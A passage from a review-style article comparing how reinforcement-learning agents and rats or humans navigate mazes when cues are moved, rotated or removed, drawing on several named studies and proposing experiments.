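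The researchers then raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, to 5.5. The agent often went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited number and ignored the real cheese. To score this, they calculated the probability p of each move along the direct path to the target and took the geometric mean,

(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n),

so that long and short paths were comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares with the cheese removed, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. If every move on a ten-step path had these probabilities, the chance of walking it without a wrong move would rise from about 1.3% to 2.6%.

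Putting real cheese on the target square redirected the agent more effectively than any of the edits to the network. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they did not find. The relocation test showed how much of the behaviour the internal explanation had left out. The edits showed which part of the network was enough to redirect the agent, which moving the cheese could not reveal.

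The two methods also agreed about when the agent would ignore the cheese. The agent sometimes ignored edited locations, as it did real cheese, and was harder to redirect to squares far from the route to the top-right corner. When the researchers copied in activity from a maze with cheese far from that corner, the agent ignored the location. In those cases the network had encoded a position for the cheese without acting on it.

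Edited activity can be as unnatural as an image with the poster blurred out, and the researchers chose the value of 5.5 by trial on one maze. Copying activity from another real maze is safer, but the network may never have had that combination of copied and original activity.

### Turning a cue while recording the units

The rotation test used on rats' place cells would also work on an artificial agent's units, and the experimenter could record where the agent searches at the same time.

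Banino and colleagues' agent would suit this experiment. Its square arena was surrounded by buildings drawn as if infinitely far away, so they indicated direction but not distance, and their arrangement stayed the same from episode to episode. As Govoni and Romanczuk say, Banino and colleagues report that removing the buildings didn't affect performance, but don't specify whether the agents trained without them or lost them only in the test. The result may therefore show only that agents can learn the task without the buildings. Rotating the buildings would show whether a trained agent follows them.

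After each arrival at the goal, the simulator moved the agent to a random place, where it had to get its bearings again. An experimenter could then rotate the buildings by 90 degrees while leaving the arena and the coloured object inside it in place. If the grid-like layer takes its orientation from the buildings, its maps should turn with them, and the place where its activity matches the stored goal code should move a quarter of the way around the arena. An agent that steers by comparing its current grid-like activity with the goal code would search there.

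To measure how far a map has turned, the experimenter can rotate the original map through every angle φ, compare each version with the new map, and take the angle φ* that gives the best match. If the cue turned by α, the map's cue weight is φ*/α, which can be compared with the weight from the agent's search. The agent may take different paths after the turn, so the two maps should cover the same places and headings. Replaying recorded actions would help, although Liu and Borisyuk, who did this, caution that it can weaken some encodings.

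| Unit maps | Search location | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Turn with the cue | Turns with the cue | The units follow the cue, and the policy may steer by them |
| Turn with the cue | Stays | The units encode the cue's direction, but the policy steers by something else |
| Stay | Turns with the cue | The policy follows the cue through other units |
| Stay | Stays | Neither depends on the cue, or the agent did not see it |

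If the units' activity and the agent's search location both turn with the buildings, the experimenter could copy the activity from the turned arena into an episode with the buildings in their original place. If the agent then searched at the turned location, this would show that the units' activity directs the search rather than only turning with it.

There seems to be no published version of this experiment that rotates a visible landmark around an agent trained by reinforcement learning, although one may exist under another description. Mini and colleagues did the equivalent for relocation when they moved the cheese and observed the network's channels, but each channel shows the maze at one moment and is not a map built up as the agent moves. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng came closer by mapping place-like units under a rotated goal vector, but the simulator supplied that vector, and they measured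 success instead of where the agent searched.

*Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator* (2025) reports that the centres of units' place fields shifted after the reward moved and the agent adapted to the new reward location. The agent's network imitates part of the hippocampus. The agent was still learning, so the shift could come from changes in the network's weights. If the weights were fixed, any change in the place fields would have to come from the moved cue or from the paths the agent took in response.

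## Where do artificial agents and animals respond differently, and why?

Few experiments have given agents and living subjects the same navigation task, and none seems to have moved an arena or turned a landmark for both. The clearest measured differences come from experiments that removed cues or blocked routes. Most other comparisons are between separate but similar experiments, or rest on similarities researchers noticed between the paths of agents and animals.

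| Test | Animals | Artificial agents | Kind of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena moved | Rats mostly search at the relative location | One agent's turning points shift when a corner moves | Similar task, loosely |
| Landmarks turned | Rats follow them | Agents that can also see resist a turned goal vector | Similar task, loosely |
| Symmetrical arena | Rats confuse matching corners | Agents try matching corners in turn | Similar task |
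| Cues missing from a plus-maze | Rats lose the fixed place but keep the fixed turn | The result depends on how much the agent sees | Same task |
| Routes blocked | Rats and people improve over ten trials | Two algorithms improve and one gets worse | Same task |
| Choice between two ways of moving | People mostly move by direction | Agents mostly move by direction | Same task |
| Shape of the path | Rodents make sharp turns or loops | Agents make sharp turns or loops | Analogy drawn by authors |

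### Moved arenas, turned landmarks and matching corners

When Hamilton and colleagues moved the pool, their rats usually searched at the same location relative to it. Liu and Borisyuk's simulated pool can't reproduce that test, because its posters hang on the pool's walls and would move with it. A comparable test would need cues in an outer room and a pool wall low enough for the agent to see over. Govoni and Romanczuk moved one corner of their arena, but this changed the arena's shape, while the rats' pool kept its shape.

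In the experiment that Commins describes, rats followed landmarks that had been rotated 180 degrees. The closest test on agents is Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's, which rotated the goal vector instead. An agent that follows that vector has no landmark to interpret, so the two experiments can't show whether agents give landmarks more or less weight than rats do.

Cheng's disoriented rats and the agents in the symmetrical two-colour pool both chose the wrong one of two matching corners about as often as the right one. But the rats made little use of panels that distinguished the corners, while the agents had no such cue. Liu and Borisyuk's agents did learn to use wall colours when the colours singled out one corner.

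Part of this difference probably comes from the procedure, because the simulated platform never moved. Cheng's rats also made some use of the panels when the food stayed in one place.

### A plus-maze without its cues

*Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability* (Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025) models a rat experiment in a plus-maze, which has four arms that meet in the middle. On each trial, a rat started from the north or south arm, a barrier closed the opposite arm, and food lay at the end of one of the side arms. The food stayed in the same arm under the allocentric rule, and was always in the arm reached by the same turn under the egocentric rule. These rules resemble the place and response conditions in Tolman's T-maze, but each rat had to learn both and work out from the rewards which one applied. Eight rats learned to do this, with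 no significant difference in performance between the rules.

The simulated maze is a small grid with two objects near the north start and two different ones near the south start. The agents learned with a version of DQN. Some networks had a recurrent layer of 50 units, which the researchers modelled on part of the hippocampus, and others had no memory. Some agents saw only the squares just ahead and to either side, while others saw the whole 9 by 9 grid. The agents trained for 10,000 trials, and the researchers switched learning off for the tests. With the narrow view, only the recurrent agents learned both rules. The memoryless agents learned to always turn right, which is correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting arm.

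In an earlier experiment without the cues, rats did much worse under the allocentric rule (p = 0.0004) but not measurably worse under the egocentric rule (p = 0.53). The recurrent agent with the narrow view showed the same pattern. It had used the objects to recognise its starting arm, and with few or no objects it defaulted to turning right, which is always correct under the egocentric rule but correct only half the time under the allocentric rule.

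Some of this agreement comes from the design of the model. The network had a separate output layer for each rule, and the researchers switched between the layers, so the agent never had to work out which rule applied. The objects also stood near the starting squares, whereas the rats' cues were on the surrounding walls. An agent could solve the allocentric task by turning left after seeing one pair of objects and right after seeing the other, without knowing where the food arm was in the room.

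Unlike the rats, agents trained with a view of the whole maze did worse under both rules as the researchers removed cues, and they failed both when no cues were left. A rat that has learned to turn right can still do so in a bare maze. The agents had learned a rule that required the same turn every time, but they had tied that turn to objects that were always in view. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agents with uninterrupted inputs similarly depended on signals they didn't need.

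Anyone comparing only the paths in the same study would have picked the wrong agent as a model of how rats use cues. Pedamonti and colleagues divided the route into seven positions and compared how long rats and agents spent at each. Among agents with the narrow view, the recurrent one matched the rats better than the memoryless one. The recurrent agent with the full view matched the rats' timing slightly better still, but it was the one that failed the egocentric task without cues, and its internal activity resembled the rats' brain recordings less.

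### One changing maze for rats, people and algorithms

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, tested nine rats, 18 people and three learning algorithms in the same maze. The maze was a square of 100 tiles, with a goal hidden on one tile and a black sheet along one side as the only landmark. The rats walked on a real platform two metres across. The people wore virtual-reality headsets, and fog over the virtual floor hid everything except the neighbouring tiles and the landmark.

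After training on the full square ended, the researchers removed tiles to block the direct route to the goal. They used 25 layouts, with 10 trials of up to 45 seconds on each. All three algorithms began with the best solution for the open maze but learned differently.

- The model-free algorithm learned a value for each move from each tile.
- The model-based algorithm recorded which tiles were present and searched for the shortest route.
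- The third used a successor representation, the prediction of future visits that Shani and Dayan's agent also used.

To compare the algorithms with the living subjects, the researchers made each algorithm follow a subject's actual path and calculated the probability that it would have made each move. They also let the algorithms choose their own routes, 100 times for each subject, and compared the shapes and positions of those routes with the subjects' paths.

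The successor representation best explained 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. Its log-likelihood on the human data was 538 units higher than the model-based algorithm's. If all 18 people completed their 250 trials, the average human trial was about 13% more probable under the successor representation than under the model-based algorithm. The same calculation gives about 11% for the rats. The advantage was small per trial but consistent across individuals.

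The algorithms also differed from rats and people in ways that the best fit does not show. The model-based algorithm reached the goal more often than either species in the first five trials on a new layout. People had caught up by the last five trials, but rats had not. Rats and people improved over the ten trials, while the model-free algorithm got worse because the later starting places needed longer detours. Rats spent more time than people near the edge of the maze. De Cothi and colleagues suggest that rats may prefer safer routes or look for places to groom, whereas the algorithms only try to reach the goal quickly.

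These results do not compare how the rats and the algorithms used landmarks. The algorithms had no black sheet and received the identity of the tile they stood on, so they never had to work out their position from a landmark. The rats had to find their position from the sheet. Between sessions, the researchers turned the sheet and the goal together by 90 degrees so that the rats could not rely on other cues in the room. The procedure therefore included a rotation test for the rats but not for the algorithms, and the rats' success shows that they could use the sheet. A rat might also have rediscovered the goal by searching after each turn, so the first trial after a turn would be the most informative.

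Two versions of the same algorithm can also respond differently to a changed maze. *Neuro-Nav* (Juliani, Barnett and colleagues, 2022) is a software library of standard mazes and learning algorithms that reproduces several findings on rodents and people. In one of its tests, the successor representation adapted when the goal moved but not when the layout changed, whereas De Cothi and colleagues' version adapted to new layouts within a few trials. The two versions update their predictions differently and were tested in different mazes, so a result from one maze may not hold in the other.

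### People and agents choosing how to move

Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2024), in *Zero-shot spatial planning in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, observed navigators' strategies without moving any cues. Every trial used 64 new objects, one in each square of a grid. Participants first learned from a top-down view where the goal and 2 to 16 other objects were. They then travelled through the grid, seeing only the object at their current position.

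On each step, participants could click an arrow to move in that direction or click a picture of a neighbouring object to move to it. Either response could lead to the same square. Clicking an arrow suggested a vector-based strategy, in which the participant was thinking about the direction of the goal. Clicking an object suggested a transition-based strategy, in which the participant was thinking about which objects were next to each other. Participants lost 50 points for each step and earned 1,000 for reaching the goal.

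The first experiment had 200 participants, and a preregistered second experiment with 100 replicated its main findings. The researchers also trained ten agents on the first experiment's conditions, using PPO and a network with memory. People and agents both did best when they could use arrows and objects. They mostly chose arrows, but switched to objects more often when they were next to the goal or a known landmark, or on a square they had already visited.

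| Effect on choosing objects over arrows | People (z) | Agents (z) |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the goal | 20.30 | 34.87 |
| Next to a known landmark | 14.67 | 29.75 |
| At a square already visited | 4.90 | 11.09 |

The z values measure how reliably each effect differs from zero, which depends on the number of trials and how much the subjects vary, so they don't show that the effects were larger in agents than in people.

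This is the closest agreement between agents and living subjects in any of the matched tasks, and the task's design helps to explain it. The arrows gave everyone perfect information about direction, and nobody had to recognise a place from a new angle or keep track of their own movements. The penalty for each step also favoured the same efficient solution for both. If people and trained agents are both good at the task, their choices should look alike even if they reach them differently. Lan and colleagues found separate groups of units for the two strategies in the best agent's memory. Disabling one group mainly harmed arrow-only performance, and disabling the other mainly harmed object-only performance. The experiment has no equivalent evidence for people, so the researchers treat this result as a prediction for future brain studies.

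### Proposed reasons for the differences

Many agents lack animals' sense of their own movement and direction. Mice found food in complete darkness by repeating their movements from the entrance. Govoni and Romanczuk's agent would receive the same input at every step in the dark, and because it has no memory, it would make the same turn every time and travel in a circle or a straight line. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Vijayabaskaran and Cheng's agent, which needed its goal vector to navigate reliably in the dark or when vision failed temporarily. They suggest that animals fall back on moving by such a vector, and updating it by path integration, whenever external cues are missing or unreliable. The lack of a sense of self-motion is the best-supported explanation for the different responses, at least in tests that remove landmarks. Agents can also have too much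 information, as in de Cothi and colleagues' maze, where the algorithms always had exact information about which tile they were on.

Real rooms also contain many redundant cues. De Cothi and colleagues surrounded the maze with curtains, rubbed chocolate milk into every well, and varied where the experimenter stood relative to the goal, to remove cues that a rat might otherwise have used. A simulated agent has only the inputs its designer supplies. Redundant cues alone don't make an agent robust, though, as the plus-maze agents with the full view show. Training with cues that sometimes fail helps more. When Pedamonti and colleagues trained the recurrent agent with each cue present only 80% of the time, it performed about 10% better in tests with missing cues. Rats have presumably met unreliable cues all their lives, but no study here varied that experience in both rats and agents.

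"Untrained" also means different things for animals and artificial agents, because their prior experience differs. The rats in the changing maze had explored it before training, and three of the nine had already learned a different shortcut task. Training on the open maze then took the rats about 24 sessions on average and the people about 41 minutes, whereas the algorithms were given the solution at the start. Experience of many places can change what an agent does in a new one. Vijayabaskaran and colleagues describe an agent, trained in a variety of indoor scenes, that could approach a pictured object in a scene it had never seen. Results from an agent trained in a single pool don't show how an agent with such varied training would respond when the pool changes.

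Living subjects also keep learning during the test. Rats and people in the changing maze reached the goal more often in the last five trials on a layout than in the first five, so a ten-trial average combines their initial response with later learning. De Cothi and colleagues let the algorithms learn during those trials too, which makes the comparison fairer. Agents that don't learn during testing, like those of Pedamonti and colleagues, can be compared on similar terms only with a rat's first trial.

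The biggest difference is the amount of training. Hamilton and colleagues tested rats after as few as 8 trials and at most 240. Liu and Borisyuk's agents trained for 3 million time steps, or at least 15,000 episodes of up to 200 steps each. Even the first copy the researchers saved after training began had trained for at least 500 episodes. Rats in the nearly full pool changed their preferred location within 36 trials, but episode counts can't identify the corresponding stage in an agent's training.

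One alternative is to compare agents and animals at similar levels of performance. When Pedamonti and colleagues compared brain recordings with network activity, they used agents from an intermediate stage of training, whose success was closer to the rats'. But similar performance doesn't guarantee use of the same cues, as the rats in the nearly full pool show.

### How far similar paths support the comparison

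Govoni and Romanczuk note that their agents' paths resemble those of rodents, and suggest that different strategies may persist in a population because each works better in some circumstances. They cite studies in which the proportions of rodents using each kind of path stayed fairly stable across trials, but that would also happen if individual rodents simply differed in skill or temperament. Stronger support comes from other studies they cite, in which rodents with restricted senses or cognition lost map-like brain activity but could still follow flexible routes using visual angles and remembered sequences. These studies show that rodents can navigate much as the agents do, but not that the sharp turns in the water pool result from navigating this way.

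Animal behaviour also varies too much to serve as a single standard for agents. The rats' preference for absolute or relative locations depended on the water level and the amount of training, so a researcher could call an agent "rat-like" for searching either.

Testing two species in the same maze helps show how large a difference between animals and artificial agents has to be before it matters. In de Cothi and colleagues' maze, the places rats and people visited had a correlation of 0.67, and people were generally better at finding the goal. If an algorithm differs from rats no more than people do, that difference is weak evidence of anything peculiar to artificial agents.

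### What a fair comparison needs

Vijayabaskaran and colleagues propose testing how a navigator generalises to identify the process behind its success. They distinguish between generalising to new sensory conditions, new spatial arrangements and new routes. A navigator that recognises only one kind of target has limited vision but may still reach that target by the same process as an animal, so failure after a change of colour or lighting is weak evidence that it navigates differently. Tests with new starting places, new goal places or changes to supposedly irrelevant surroundings are more informative, because they can reveal a memorised sequence of moves or a cue the experimenter overlooked.

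By this standard, the matched studies are incomplete. De Cothi and colleagues tested whether rats, people and algorithms could find new routes. Pedamonti and colleagues lengthened the corridor of the simulated maze from 4 steps to as many as 32, and the recurrent agent still made the correct turn. However, they compared the agent with rats on missing cues in the original maze, not on longer corridors. To test whether a navigator uses the arrangement of landmarks to find a hidden goal, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues recommend starting it from new places and then rotating or shifting all the landmarks together.

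In that last test, the landmarks conflict with signals from the rat's inner ear, but an agent that has only egocentric views has no other signal for them to conflict with. The experimenter can make the rat and the agent more alike by giving the agent a movement signal that gradually accumulates errors, or by disorienting the rat.

The agent and the animal also need to have the same behaviours available. If the landmarks disappear, a rat may switch to following a remembered vector, which an agent without path integration cannot do. The rat's success would then be weak evidence about how heavily it had relied on the landmarks.

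Shared software could make the mazes identical, but Neuro-Nav's agents store separate values for each state of the maze, and Juliani and colleagues say that such agents can't learn from the varied sensory input that humans and other animals use. The virtual version of de Cothi and colleagues' maze may be a better starting point, because a program can draw the same scene for a person and an agent that learns from images. De Cothi and colleagues suggest changing the distant cues in future work. An experimenter could rotate the black wall during a mid-trial blackout and compare where the person and the agent, with its policy frozen, head next.
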